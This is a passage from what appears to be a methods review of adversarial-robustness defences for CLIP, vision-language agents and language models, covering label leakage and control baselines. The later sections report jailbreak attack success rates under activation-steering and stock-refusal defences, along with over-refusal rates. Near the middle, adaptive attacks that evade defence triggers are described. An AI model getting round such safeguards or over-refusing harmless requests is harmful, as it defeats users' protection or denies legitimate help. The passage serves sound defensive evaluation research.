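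### MeanSparse: a shared anchor with a threshold

MeanSparse (Amini et al., 2024) also uses shared anchors. The defender records the mean of each internal feature over the training data. At test time, the defence sets any feature that is within a threshold of its mean to that mean, and leaves the others unchanged. Amini and colleagues claim that these small deviations contain little that the classifier needs but plenty that an attacker can use.

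Suppose a feature has a mean of 1.0 and the threshold is 0.2. MeanSparse changes a value of 1.1 to 1.0 and leaves 1.5 unchanged. The shared-point baseline with λ = 0.2 changes the same two values to 1.08 and 1.4. In effect, MeanSparse applies a pull strength of either 0 or 1 to each feature of each image.

This difference matters because a threshold can erase a small perturbation and leave a large genuine signal unchanged. A threshold can also fail, because an attacker who knows it can concentrate on features already outside it.

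Zhang and colleagues list MeanSparse at 59.6% robust accuracy and 78.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, under AutoAttack at 4/255. Most of that robustness comes from the adversarially trained network to which MeanSparse is added. Two adversarially trained networks in the same comparison score 57.7% and 59.6% without MeanSparse. Comparing MeanSparse with the identity control, the same network with the threshold set to zero, would show how much the threshold adds. A linear pull toward the same means, with λ chosen to move the features as far on average as MeanSparse does, would then test whether the threshold matters or whether any movement toward the mean helps.

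### Anchors computed from noisy copies

Three recent defences for CLIP share one operator. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, attribute it to two earlier methods, AOM and Defend-CLIP, and build their own on it. The defender makes several copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, embeds them all and averages the embeddings. The average is the anchor, f_anc, and the defence replaces the original embedding f by

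f + α(f_anc − f)

For α between 0 and 1, this has the same form as the shared-point baseline, with α as the pull strength, except that each image has its own anchor. At α = 1, the anchor replaces the embedding. Above 1, the embedding moves past the anchor to the other side.

Going past the anchor looks odd, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Let the attack shift a clean embedding u to u + d, and suppose that averaging over noise undoes a fraction ρ of the shift. The anchor is then u + (1 − ρ)d, and the defence returns

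u + (1 − αρ)d

If noise undoes a quarter of the shift, α = 4 removes all of it, whereas stopping at the anchor leaves three quarters in place. But ρ is unknown and changes with the attack. If noise undoes half of the shift and α is still 4, the defence overshoots u and leaves the embedding as far from it as the attack did, on the opposite side. The argument also assumes that noise only undoes the attack, but in practice noise moves clean embeddings as well, and α multiplies that movement too.

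A shared anchor can't be used this way because a λ above 1 makes the weight on the image negative, which reverses the classifier's ranking, apart from the fixed bonuses. The noise-averaged anchor avoids this reversal because it keeps most of the image's content.

The three methods differ mainly in when and how strongly they intervene. AOM and Defend-CLIP use one noise level for all images, but Defend-CLIP corrects the embedding only when a score suggests an attack. The score measures how much further the embedding moves under strong noise than under weak noise, relative to the movement under weak noise. ReACT-CLIP uses this score, r, to set each image's noise level to 0.03 + 0.042r. It also checks whether a slight spatial change to the image alters the predicted probabilities, and leaves the embedding unchanged if the two signals together are too low.

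Malik and colleagues report about 60% robust accuracy, averaged over 12 datasets, for budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. They tested against an oblivious attack, and fitted the formula for the noise level to images from Caltech256, one of the 12 datasets, using the same kind of attack. This doesn't make the 60% figure wrong, but the figure applies only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

### Anchors from flipped, rotated and blurred copies

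*ATAC* uses geometric copies instead of noisy ones. It embeds five altered versions of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15° or 30° in either direction, and subtracts each embedding from the original's. The mean of the five differences is d̄. If the differences point in similar directions, with an average cosine to d̄ above 0.85, the defence replaces the image's embedding f with f + 7d̄. Otherwise it leaves f unchanged. *ATAC* claims that d̄ points back towards the image's original meaning.

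As printed in *ATAC*, d̄ is the original embedding minus the mean of the copies, so adding 7d̄ moves the embedding away from the copies, whereas ReACT-CLIP moves toward its copies. If flipping and rotating partly undo an attack, as *ATAC* argues, the printed formula would make the attack's effect worse. Either the formula's sign is a misprint or the method works for some other reason, and an evaluator should check the code to find out which before designing a control.

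The factor of 7 is also large. If d̄ has a length of 0.5, then 7d̄ has a length of 3.5, compared with 1 for the image embedding, so the difference vector mostly determines the result. In the ablations for *ATAC*, the factor hardly mattered above 3, as one would expect if the classifier were by then labelling the difference vector and largely ignoring the picture. This also fits another ablation, in which lowering the threshold to 0.7 or less made clean accuracy extremely low. The correction ruins clean images, so clean accuracy depends on a threshold high enough to keep it from being applied to them.

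Under an oblivious attack at 4/255, the method in *ATAC* averages 80.9% robust accuracy on 13 datasets. This is higher than its 60.2% clean accuracy, and label leakage probably inflates it. Under the paper's two adaptive attacks, robust accuracy on six of the datasets falls from 76.7% to 24.3% when the attacker tries to avoid triggering the correction, and to 7.2% when the attacker triggers it deliberately and accounts for its effect.

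ZeroPur (2024) shifts the attacked image so that its features move toward those of a blurred copy, then continues in roughly that direction. The rationale is that blurring removes some of the perturbation, so moving toward the blurred copy should also move the image toward clean images. The simplest control is to classify the blurred copy itself. If that recovers most of the accuracy gain, the remaining steps contribute little.

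### Learned distributions

Diffusion purification differs from both kinds of defence because it has no simple anchor. A diffusion model is a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images through many small denoising steps. The defender usually adds some noise to the input to drown out the perturbation, then runs the model to remove the noise. The result depends on both the input and what the model learned from its training images, whereas a shared anchor ignores the input and a noise-averaged anchor requires no model of clean images. Such a defence could in principle restore detail that the attack destroyed, which no pull toward an anchor can do. Attacking it properly also takes a lot of computation. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), the adaptive attack differentiates through every denoising step and averages over the random noise. Running that attack for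 longer on 20 web pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points and another's by 2.5.

### Matching the control to the claim

The shared-point baseline can test any claim about where a shared anchor lies, and whether a defence does more than move every input toward one point. It can't show whether an input-specific anchor contains the right information about its own image. That requires a control that runs the same defence with information from a different image.

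| Defence | Claim | Control that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | The blank sentence indicates where clean images lie | The same pull toward an unrelated sentence or a random vector |
| MeanSparse | Small deviations from the mean help attackers more than the classifier | A linear pull toward the same means |
| AOM, Defend-CLIP, ReACT-CLIP | Noise shows how the attack moved this image | The correction computed from another image |
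| *ATAC* | Flips and rotations show the way back for this image | The correction computed from another image, with the original threshold test |
| ZeroPur | The blurred copy shows the way back for this image | The blurred copy classified directly, then another image's blurred copy |
| Diffusion purification | The model knows what clean images look like | A blur or other cheap transformation that changes the image equally |

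One way to use the wrong image is to swap anchors, so that image i moves toward the anchor of image j, giving (1 − α)f_i + αf_anc,j. This works for small α, and perhaps for any α up to 1. Above 1, image i has a negative weight, so accuracy would collapse whether or not the defence's claim is true, and beating this control would not support the claim.

A fairer control swaps the displacement and keeps the image:

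f_i + α(f_anc,j − f_j)

Image i now keeps its full weight and receives the correction computed for image j. If robust accuracy is as high as before, the correction wasn't specific to the image. If it drops sharply, the defence used information from the individual input, which could be either the clean content or a trace of the attack.

Averaging the displacements over many images gives a single vector v̄, and adding αv̄ to every embedding is equivalent to the shared-point baseline. CLIP's labels don't depend on an embedding's length, so f + αv̄ produces the same labels as a pull toward v̄, rescaled to length one, with λ/(1 − λ) = α‖v̄‖. An evaluator can therefore split an input-specific defence into a part common to all images and a part specific to each. The common part may well be substantial for the noise-based methods, because adding noise probably moves most photographs toward the region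 where CLIP places grainy pictures.

For *ATAC*, swapping displacements between images of different classes could be especially informative. If the difference vector dominates the result, the classifier may assign the recipient image the class of image j, which supplied the displacement. That would be direct evidence that the displacement contains a label.

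## Why can a defence be more accurate under attack than on clean images?

The attacker uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so a defence that reverses the perturbation can recover that label, even for images that the model got wrong before the attack. On Country211, where the classifier has to name the country in which a photograph was taken, *ATAC* reports that undefended CLIP gets 15.3% of the clean photographs right, while CLIP with the proposed correction gets 65.6% right under attack. At least 50 of those 65.6 points must come from photographs that CLIP misclassified before the attack.

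### How the attack gives the label away

An untargeted attack raises the loss of the true label y even when the model already misclassifies the clean image, which pushes the features further from y. The direction of that push depends on y. A defence that estimates the direction and moves the features the opposite way moves them toward y, and if it moves them far enough, the model predicts y.

Undoing the attack exactly isn't enough, because that only returns the features to where the model was wrong. Let m be the true label's margin over its strongest rival on the clean image, and suppose the attack lowers this margin by D. If noise undoes a fraction ρ of the attack's displacement and the defence multiplies that correction by α, the final margin is

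m + (αρ − 1)D

With D = 1, two images that start near the boundary end up like this:

| Image | Clean margin | After the attack | Corrected, αρ = 1 | Corrected, αρ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally correct | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Originally misclassified | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The misclassified image becomes correct once αρ exceeds 1 + |m|/D, which is 1.2 here. If a stronger attack lowers the margin by 4 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 1.05. So a stronger attack can reveal more labels, as long as noise still undoes the same fraction of it. Malik and colleagues use the term "label leakage" for the credit a defence gets for such images.

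Real features move roughly along one line. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called DBD. It makes 31 altered copies of an image, averages the features of the 16 on which CLIP is most confident, and moves the image's features toward that average and beyond it. This correction had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the direction back to the clean features. Across 15 datasets and three attack settings, stopping at the average gave 34.8% robust accuracy. Moving 2.5 times as far gave 92.1%, while undefended CLIP classifies only 60.6% of the clean images correctly.

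DBD is nearly the same as the defence in *ATAC* but moves toward the altered copies, which suggests that the sign in *ATAC*'s printed formula is a misprint.

### An older effect with a different cause

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, described "label leaking" in a network they had trained on attacked ImageNet images. The attack took one gradient step away from the true label. The network scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% under the same attack at 8/255. A network trained and tested with an attack that steps toward the least likely label instead scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack. They suspected that the first network had learned to recognise the simple pattern that a one-step attack leaves in the image.

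They also found that the effect vanished with attacks of many steps, presumably because the results are less predictable. But defences that correct features can still show the effect under such attacks. Malik and colleagues used 10 steps and Liu and colleagues up to 100, and both found robust accuracy far above clean accuracy. A correction only has to reverse whatever displacement the attack produced, so it doesn't have to recognise a pattern from training.

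Leakage can also go unnoticed when robust accuracy stays below clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an older network for handwritten digits and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused many more errors than that, so robust accuracy was still lower than clean accuracy at the budget they used.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy under attack than on clean images even when the attack didn't use true labels. In networks trained on one-step attacks, a small move in the attack's direction slightly lowered the loss, so the attack made the images easier to classify.

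### How much leakage adds

Malik and colleagues measured leakage in AOM and Defend-CLIP, the two defences that move an image's features toward and past the average features of its noisy copies. They used 12 datasets with 142,606 test images, on which undefended CLIP averages 66.5% clean accuracy. They attacked every image, including those CLIP already got wrong, and varied α and the amount of noise.

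With α = 2.4, robust accuracy peaked at 73.5% for a budget of 1/255, 81.9% for 4/255, 80.6% for 8/255 and 85.3% for 16/255. Even if the defence had restored every image that CLIP originally classified correctly, at least 18.8 points of the 85.3% would have come from images that CLIP originally misclassified. At that peak, the correction fixed about two-thirds of the originally misclassified images.

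Robust accuracy also kept rising with α and passed 66.5% at around α = 1.4 to 1.5 for every budget. Anyone who tunes α on scores like these will pick the largest value they try. Leakage can therefore distort a defence's design as well as its reported accuracy, by favouring corrections that overshoot.

At Defend-CLIP's published setting, the inflation was much smaller, at 3.7, 4.5, 2.3 and 0.5 points for the same four budgets. The published α is 1.2, so in the linear sketch noise has to undo more than five-sixths of the displacement before any label leaks. Malik and colleagues suggest that the fixed noise level is too weak to produce much leakage at the larger budgets. The inflation was largest on datasets where CLIP does badly, because they have more misclassified images that can become correct under attack.

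### The same correction without an attack

Malik and colleagues tested whether these corrections are just good at fixing CLIP's mistakes. They applied the correction to images that CLIP had misclassified, without attacking them first, and almost none became correct at any noise level. When they attacked the same images and then applied the same correction, tens of thousands became correct. The attack was the only difference, so it must have supplied the information that the correction used.

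This is the most convincing experiment on the question, but it is unclear from the description whether Defend-CLIP's gate, which leaves an image alone unless it looks attacked, was active during the control. If it was, some images stayed wrong because the defence never changed them. This probably can't explain the whole result. In a separate test on images that CLIP got right, a gate based on the same signal sent about 26% of clean images to the correction. At that rate, around 12,000 of the misclassified images would still have gone through the correction. Repeating the control with the gate forced open would remove the doubt.

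### Attacks that use less of the true label

*ATAC* reported the same excess in November 2025, nine months before Malik and colleagues, and gave much the same explanation. It varies how much the attack depends on the true label and measures robust accuracy on six datasets. Clean accuracy on these datasets averages 60.8% for undefended CLIP and 58.1% for the defended version.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | *ATAC* |
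|---|---|---|
| Standard untargeted attack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| Budget raised to 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| Stops as soon as the label is wrong | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Moves the features as far as possible, ignoring labels | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Pushes toward a chosen wrong label | 0.2% | 35.4% |

The strangest result is at a budget of 127.5/255. An attacker with that budget could turn every image solid grey, leaving the classifier nothing to use. Yet the defence scores 28 points above undefended CLIP's accuracy on clean images. The extra correct labels probably came from the attack itself.

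Robust accuracy drops sharply when the attack relies less on the true label. *ATAC* says that the excess over clean accuracy then "completely disappears". This is true on average, but on DTD, a texture dataset, robust accuracy is still 49.7% under the attack that stops at the first wrong label, compared with 40.6% on clean images. That attack should leave images that were already misclassified almost unchanged. Perhaps the code took one step before it checked the label, and a single step away from the true label already reveals something about it.

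*ATAC* also claims that its method still does about as well as its competitors, or better, when the attack has little or no access to true labels. The strongest competitor is R-TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image and averages 32.6% on these six datasets. *ATAC*'s method leads R-TPT by 49 points under the standard attack, 22 when the attack stops early, 5 when the attack doesn't use labels and 3 when the attack is targeted. Under the targeted attack, *ATAC*'s method is ahead on three datasets and behind on the other three.

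But R-TPT's 32.6% comes from the standard attack in all these comparisons. Nobody ran R-TPT against the other attacks. It might well do better against the one that ignores labels, which is clearly weaker, since even undefended CLIP keeps 10% accuracy under it. The defence seems to retain some robustness without the label's help, but these numbers don't establish that it keeps its lead over R-TPT.

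The two papers agree that the attack encodes the true label and that the correction exploits it. *ATAC* treats the encoded label as a flaw in untargeted attacks and keeps the 80.9% average over all 13 datasets as its main result, whereas Malik and colleagues treat the extra accuracy as a scoring error and remove it.

*ATAC* weakens the attack's use of the label for all images at once, so the fall from 81.4% to 35.4% combines the loss of label leakage with a failure to restore images that CLIP had originally classified correctly. At least four in ten of those images must have stayed misclassified under the targeted attack. Malik and colleagues instead sort the images by CLIP's original answer, which isolates the leakage but doesn't show how much the encoded label helps with the rest.

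### Replacing the true label with the model's own answer

Kurakin and colleagues recommended in 2016 that evaluators attack the label the model predicts instead of the true one. Liu and colleagues ran this test on DBD. On six datasets, DBD averages 92.4% robust accuracy when the attack uses true labels and 66.8% when it uses CLIP's predictions. The second figure is close to CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%.

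For an image that CLIP gets right, the predicted label is the true label, so the two attacks are the same apart from any randomness. The entire 25.6-point difference must therefore come from images that CLIP originally got wrong. Those make up only 32.5% of the total, so the true-label attack helped DBD classify most of them correctly. On a dataset of aircraft models, robust accuracy drops from 71.9% to 26.3% when the attack uses the predicted label instead of the true one.

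Liu and colleagues present the excess as a strength of DBD, evidence that it makes full use of what the attack reveals. This is a fair description of the mechanism but a misleading measure of protection, because an attacker has no reason to attack an image that the model already gets wrong. The remaining 66.8% is still impressive for an oblivious attack, and leakage can't explain it.

### Attacking only the images that the model got right

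To avoid this problem, Malik and colleagues run the undefended model first and attack only the images it classifies correctly. The others go through the defence unattacked, so only the defence can correct their classification.

AutoAttack normally works this way too, since it skips images the model already gets wrong. This may explain why DBD's accuracy drops from 92.4% under the standard attack to 69.8% under AutoAttack on the same six datasets, and why the accuracy of the method in *ATAC* drops from 81.4% to 60.2% on its six datasets.

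Robust accuracy can exceed the undefended model's clean accuracy without any leakage, because a defence can make the classifier better in general. Malik and colleagues' claim that this is "impossible under a correctly-scored evaluation" is therefore too strong. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) includes results for TTE, which averages over several altered views of each image. Without any attack, TTE raised CLIP's accuracy from 68.1% to 71.5% on ImageNet and from 65.0% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100. If a mild attack then lowered the CIFAR-100 accuracy by 3 points, to 69.9%, it would still be above the undefended model's 65.0%.

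DBD may be a real case of this. Its 69.8% under AutoAttack is 2.3 points above CLIP's clean accuracy, and averaging views raises DBD's clean accuracy on those datasets to 68.6%. But such repairs are usually small, so they are a poor explanation for an excess of 20 points or more. In the tests for *ATAC*, TTE raised average clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

When Malik and colleagues re-score their sweeps, counting only images that CLIP originally got right, no setting exceeds 66.5%. Those images make up 66.5% of the total, so no setting could have scored higher, and the result adds no evidence that leakage caused the excess. The attack-free control does provide such evidence.

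A defended model's own clean accuracy is a firmer limit, because an attacker may leave the image unchanged. The strongest attack within the budget can therefore never leave a model more accurate than it is on clean images. Actual attacks can be weaker than this, especially oblivious ones. Even under the remedy, AOM is more accurate under attack than on clean images. Across the 12 datasets, it scores 50.6% on clean images and 55.9% at 1/255. On the nine datasets where Malik and colleagues ran a 100-step attack, it scores 51.9% on clean images and 61.1% at 4/255.

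The same sketch offers a possible explanation. AOM corrects every image, attacked or not, which damages many clean ones. If the damage lowers the margin by h, a clean image ends at m − h and an attacked one at m − h + (αρ − 1)D. Whenever αρ is above 1, the attacked image has the larger margin, because the overshoot toward the true label offsets some of the damage. So the remedy removes label leakage as defined, but the encoded label can still help with images that CLIP originally classified correctly.

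For the same reason, accuracy that rises with the attack budget doesn't prove leakage, although Malik and colleagues treat it as a symptom. Under the remedy, their own defence's accuracy rises from 58.5% at a budget of 1/255 to 61.0% at 4/255. They attribute this to the gate, which misses some of the weaker attacks.

A stricter score would count an image as robust only if the defended model classifies both the clean and the attacked version correctly. It would still credit a defence for the attacked images it really repairs, and AOM could score at most 50.6%.

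### Why the shared-point baseline doesn't reveal leakage

The shared-point baseline can't overshoot. With a linear last layer, if an attack has lowered the true label's margin over a rival from m to m − D, the pull turns it into

(1 − λ)(m − D) + λm(c)

The attack still lowers the margin by (1 − λ)D, which is positive for every λ below 1. The other term, λm(c), is the same for every image, so it can't reverse a displacement that differs from one image to the next. With two classes, any image the baseline misclassifies without an attack therefore stays misclassified when an attack lowers the true label's margin.

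With more classes there are occasional exceptions. Suppose CLIP labels a clean picture of a dog "wolf", and the attack raises "frog" while lowering "wolf" more than "dog". A pull that happens to penalise "frog" could then let "dog" win. This depends on a coincidence between the attack and the anchor, whereas a correction that reverses each image's displacement recovers labels systematically. (The derivation covers pulls on features, not on pixels.)

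Subtracting the baseline therefore does not remove the leakage from the gain over null. If a shared-point baseline scored 5% on DBD's six datasets under either attack, DBD's gain over null would be 87.4 points when the attack uses true labels and 61.8 points when it uses predicted ones. Both gains are large, and the baseline alone would not reveal that 25.6 points of the first came from images that CLIP had never classified correctly.

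An evaluator also needs the attack-free control, which runs the defence on the originally misclassified images twice, once without an attack and once after an attack on the true label. Any gate is forced open both times. Images that become correct without an attack count as repairs, and those that become correct only after the attack count as leakage.

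## What happened when papers ran simple controls beside their defences?

When papers run a simple control beside a defence, the defence usually performs better overall, but the results often don't support part of the explanation for its success. One purifier easily beats JPEG compression, even though the component meant to locate the attack has no detectable benefit. One method of steering a language model protects it no better than a stock refusal message.

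None of the experiments below uses the exact shared-point baseline. They use related controls, such as filters, compression, noise, random directions and a push applied in the same way to every prompt. Kurakin and colleagues' contrast experiment came closer to the baseline for pixels, but they were testing how well attacks survive such changes and did not include a defence for comparison.

### A blur against a defence for CLIP

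*Backdoor as Probe* proposes BaP, a defence that edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images trigger a measurable response and most clean ones don't. BaP then adds a small correction to the pixels of any image that triggers the response. Two of the correction's steps, which the paper calls the escape, push the image's features away from their current position, and a third moves them toward the features of clean images.

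The paper compares BaP with seven other defences. One is a low-pass filter, which blurs a picture by removing its finest detail. It has no model of clean images or of attacks, so it works here as a cheap-transformation control. These are some of the results for ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, under PGD with 10 steps and a budget of 1/255:

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Filter, clean | Filter, attacked | BaP, clean | BaP, attacked |
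|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 94.3% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 72.8% | 40.3% | 62.3% | 28.6% |
| Caltech101 | 85.3% | 86.3% | 77.5% | 84.2% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | 68.1% | 64.2% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| StanfordCars | 73.0% | 67.6% | 33.9% | 71.8% | 63.3% |

The blur is more robust than BaP on five of the 16 datasets, including both versions of CIFAR. The result on one of the five, a two-class set of tissue images, means little because both methods score close to the 50% that a constant answer would get. BaP has higher robust accuracy on average, about 55% against 48%, and its lead is large on datasets such as StanfordCars, where the classes differ in small details that a blur removes.

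On CIFAR-100, the filter also raises clean accuracy by almost 8 points, probably because CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide and have to be enlarged about sevenfold for CLIP. An enlarged picture has no fine detail to lose, so the filter removes mostly enlargement artefacts and the perturbation. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the filter also wins on Caltech101 and Caltech256, whose photographs are larger.

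The result depends heavily on the version of CLIP. On ViT-B/16, the paper's default, BaP beats the filter on all 16 datasets and averages 52.3% against 34.5%. On the larger model, the filter does better on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy there rises from 40.4% to 71.0%, while BaP's falls from 59.1% to 53.7%. BaP's settings may suit the smaller model better. In the paper's sensitivity tests, the choice of which layer to edit affected robustness more than the other settings did.

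The main table also overstates how much the filter lowers clean accuracy. It lists the filter's average clean accuracy on the default model as 56.7%, but the 16 rows above that figure average 60.4%. The filter therefore lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points, not 6.9, and BaP lowers it by 2.5.

### How the lead changes with the attack

The paper also tests the default model at a budget of 4/255, with results by type of dataset. Weighting them by the number of datasets gives these averages:

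| Attack at 4/255 | Filter | BaP | BaP's gain over the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.5% | 42.3% | 19.8 points |
| AutoAttack, targeted variant | 18.6% | 22.1% | 3.4 points |

Switching to the stronger attack lowers the filter's score by about 4 points and BaP's by about 20. On the four specialised datasets (aircraft, satellite images, textures and tissue), the filter scores 16.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 13.8% for BaP.

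Label leakage may explain part of the difference. BaP's escape pushes features away from where the attack left them, which can move them back toward the true label. On aircraft pictures, BaP scores higher under the 1/255 attack (22.4%) than on clean images (20.7%), which is the warning sign described in the previous section. A blur isn't designed to reverse the attack's displacement, so it probably gains less from label information hidden in that displacement.

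### Which part of BaP does the work

*Backdoor as Probe* also tests the correction with parts removed, averaging results over the 16 datasets. With only the loss that moves features toward the range of clean ones, robust accuracy is 21.3%. Adding a second loss, which aligns features with one precomputed direction shared by all images, raises it to 22.3%. Adding the escape raises it to 52.3%.

The shared direction, the part of BaP most like a shared anchor, contributes one point. Without the escape, which moves the image away from its current features, the defence is 12 points less robust than the blur. Almost all of the defence's benefit therefore depends on the escape. The natural control for that step is a random perturbation of the same size, which is not among the seven competing defences.

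In another control, the paper changes a phrase that BaP needs when it edits the layer. The default is "a white teapot", and replacing it with "a red sports car", "a wooden chair" or "a cute cat" changes robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Here the lack of an effect supports the paper's claim that the phrase only labels an output direction and could be almost anything.

### A purifier for agents that read screens

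*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* runs a more careful comparison, using a protocol called AgenticPure. Its agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at a rendered shop page and chooses one of five products. An oblivious attacker tries to make the agent choose a wrong product by visibly altering that product's photograph, by up to 64/255 per pixel value.

The paper mainly tests a fast version of a diffusion purifier called Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which runs the network four times. It compares this purifier with JPEG compression, colour reduction and added random noise. For each of these simple transformations, the paper uses the setting that lowers clean accuracy the most without exceeding the purifier's drop of 3.0 points.

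| Defence | Clean cost | Robust accuracy on 60 pages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC purifier | 3.0 points | 85.0% | 76.7–92.5 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 28.3–51.7 |
| Colours reduced to 3 bits | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 28.3–51.7 |
| Random noise | 2.5 points | 33.8% | 22.9–45.0 |
| JPEG, quality 10 (not matched) | 7.5 points | 68.3% | 56.7–80.0 |

The purifier beat the best matched transformation by 45.0 points, with an interval of 30.8 to 55.8. The paper repeated the test on held-out pages showing classes of product it hadn't used during development. On 273 attacked pages, the purifier kept 83.2% (78.8–87.4) and the matched transformations at most 44.0% (38.1–49.8). With a second agent, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the purifier scored 78.3% and the matched transformations at most 28.3%.

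This is strong evidence that the purifier does more than disturb the input, but the 45-point figure makes it look slightly better than it is. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 37 of the 60 pages, so the undefended agent was right on at most 38.3% of them. The matched transformations therefore added very little, and beating them by 45 points is almost the same as beating no defence by that much. I'd give more weight to the comparison with JPEG at quality 10, which lowers clean accuracy by more than twice as many points as the purifier and is still almost 17 points less robust.

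The attack also favours the purifier over the controls. The attacker optimised these perturbations to survive JPEG at qualities from 60 to 95, along with rescaling, noise and blur, but never optimised them against a diffusion model. This is reasonable, since websites compress and resize photographs, but it makes the attack partly adaptive to the controls and oblivious to the purifier. However, the purifier stays well ahead when the attacker targets each defence directly.

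### The mask that adds nothing detectable

DC uses two noise levels, a higher one inside a mask and a lower one elsewhere. The mask covers the 15% of the page where the model's internal activity is highest. The idea is that the input shows where purification is most needed.

The paper removed the mask and left the rest of the purifier unchanged. On the 60 development pages, robust accuracy under the full set of attacks was 87.5% with the mask and 84.2% without it, a difference of 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2), so the mask could still have added about 9 points. On the 273 held-out pages, the difference was 1.6 points (interval −0.7 to 4.0).

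An ordinary significance test can't show that a component is useless, because it may find no effect simply for lack of data. The paper therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the two versions differ by at least 5 points and counts them as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The results on the held-out pages met this standard. The component could still add a point or two, but that can't explain much of a 45-point lead.

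The purifier as a whole passes the comparison with simple transformations, but its mask fails the component-removal control. Both results make sense if the robustness comes from adding noise everywhere and letting the diffusion model rebuild the page. The failed control weakens the claim that the mask finds where to purify. Extending the mask to the whole page didn't help either, and clean accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

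### Estimated noise against fixed noise

Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise to add to each part of the page. The paper compared it with a fixed noise level that gave the same clean accuracy, 90.5%. Estimating the noise level from the input made the defence less robust here. SSNI kept 56.7% robust accuracy and the fixed level kept 75.0%, a difference of 18.3 points (8.3–30.0). On the held-out pages, the fixed level was 17.9 points better (12.8–23.4).

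In a second comparison, the paper fixed the noise at 0.048, the average level that SSNI set for attacked pages, and robust accuracy was only 33.3%. This comparison, unlike the first, makes SSNI's estimates look valuable.

The estimates on the attacked photographs largely explain this. SSNI adds noise at a level of about 0.078 there, well above the page average, so it does put more noise where the attack is. But it would do so even without the attack. A smooth, low-frequency attack raised the level by only about 1%, so the estimator was responding to the photograph and hardly at all to the attack. The comparison at equal clean accuracy is more useful to someone choosing a defence, because its users would notice lost accuracy.

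A third purifier, DiffCAP, does little better than a simple transformation. It kept 30.0% against the full set of attacks and lost 1.0 point on clean inputs. JPEG compression at quality 95, which is barely visible, kept 28.3% with the same clean loss. DC and DiffCAP both use a diffusion model, so using one doesn't guarantee a gain over null. DiffCAP seems to add too little noise to remove a perturbation this strong.

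### Steering every prompt the same way

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. To find the vector, researchers usually average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) steer a model to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its safety training. A detector checks each prompt once, and if it flags the prompt as harmful, the defence adds a "refusal direction" to the model's activations for the whole answer.

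They also ran the defence without the detector, so every prompt received the same push, which replaces z with z + αû for a fixed vector û and strength α. This is the closest of these experiments to the shared-point baseline. If a linear classifier came directly after the push, the push would act like the baseline and only add a fixed bonus to each class's score. A language model has many nonlinear layers after the push, so the two may behave differently.

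They tested Falcon-Mamba-7B with 200 harmful prompts for each kind of jailbreak:

| Defence | Attack success, injected prefix | Attack success, role-play | Attack success, fictional framing | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Same push for every prompt | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Push only when the detector fires | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

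The attack success rates are identical with and without the detector, as one would expect if it fired on nearly every jailbreak, since both versions would then treat those prompts the same way. The detector reduces the damage to harmless requests but adds no protection. Judged on attack success alone, a model that refuses 86% of harmless requests would look as good as one that refuses 12%.

The 12.0% is probably too low, because the detector had been trained to let through harmless prompts from the same benchmark. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the gated defence refused 46.3%. In another model, Zamba2-7B, pushing every prompt added 99.0 points to over-refusal and the gated version added none, but the detector had again been trained to let these prompts through.

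### A stock refusal does as well

An even simpler control is to return a fixed refusal message when the detector flags a prompt, and leave the activations alone. Bosco and Srinivasan tried this and found that steering only matched it. On the harder harmless prompts, the fixed message replaced 47.5% of answers, compared with 46.3% refusals for steering.

This control gives every flagged prompt the same output, much as a pull strength of 1 would, and leaves the other prompts unchanged. It does as well as steering, so the detector accounts for essentially all of the protection. This includes the result that would otherwise look most impressive, an attack success rate of 1.0% when an attacker optimised prompts against the defence. The detector flagged all 100 of those prompts, so a stock refusal would have stopped them too.

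Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge all this and don't present steering as a better defence. They claim that a refusal direction found in one kind of language model also works in another kind with a different internal design. The stock refusal doesn't affect that claim, which they tested with controls on the direction itself.

### Does the direction matter, or the place where it is added?

Each layer of these models computes an output and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. Earlier work often found steering directions in the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan found theirs in the layer's output before it was added, and this worked much better. The improvement could have come from a better direction, a better place to apply it, or stronger steering.

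They kept the size of the push the same and varied the other two factors, using 100 prompts for each combination:

| Direction found in | Push applied to | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output | New output | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| New output | Running total | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| Running total | Running total | 100.0% | 48.0% |

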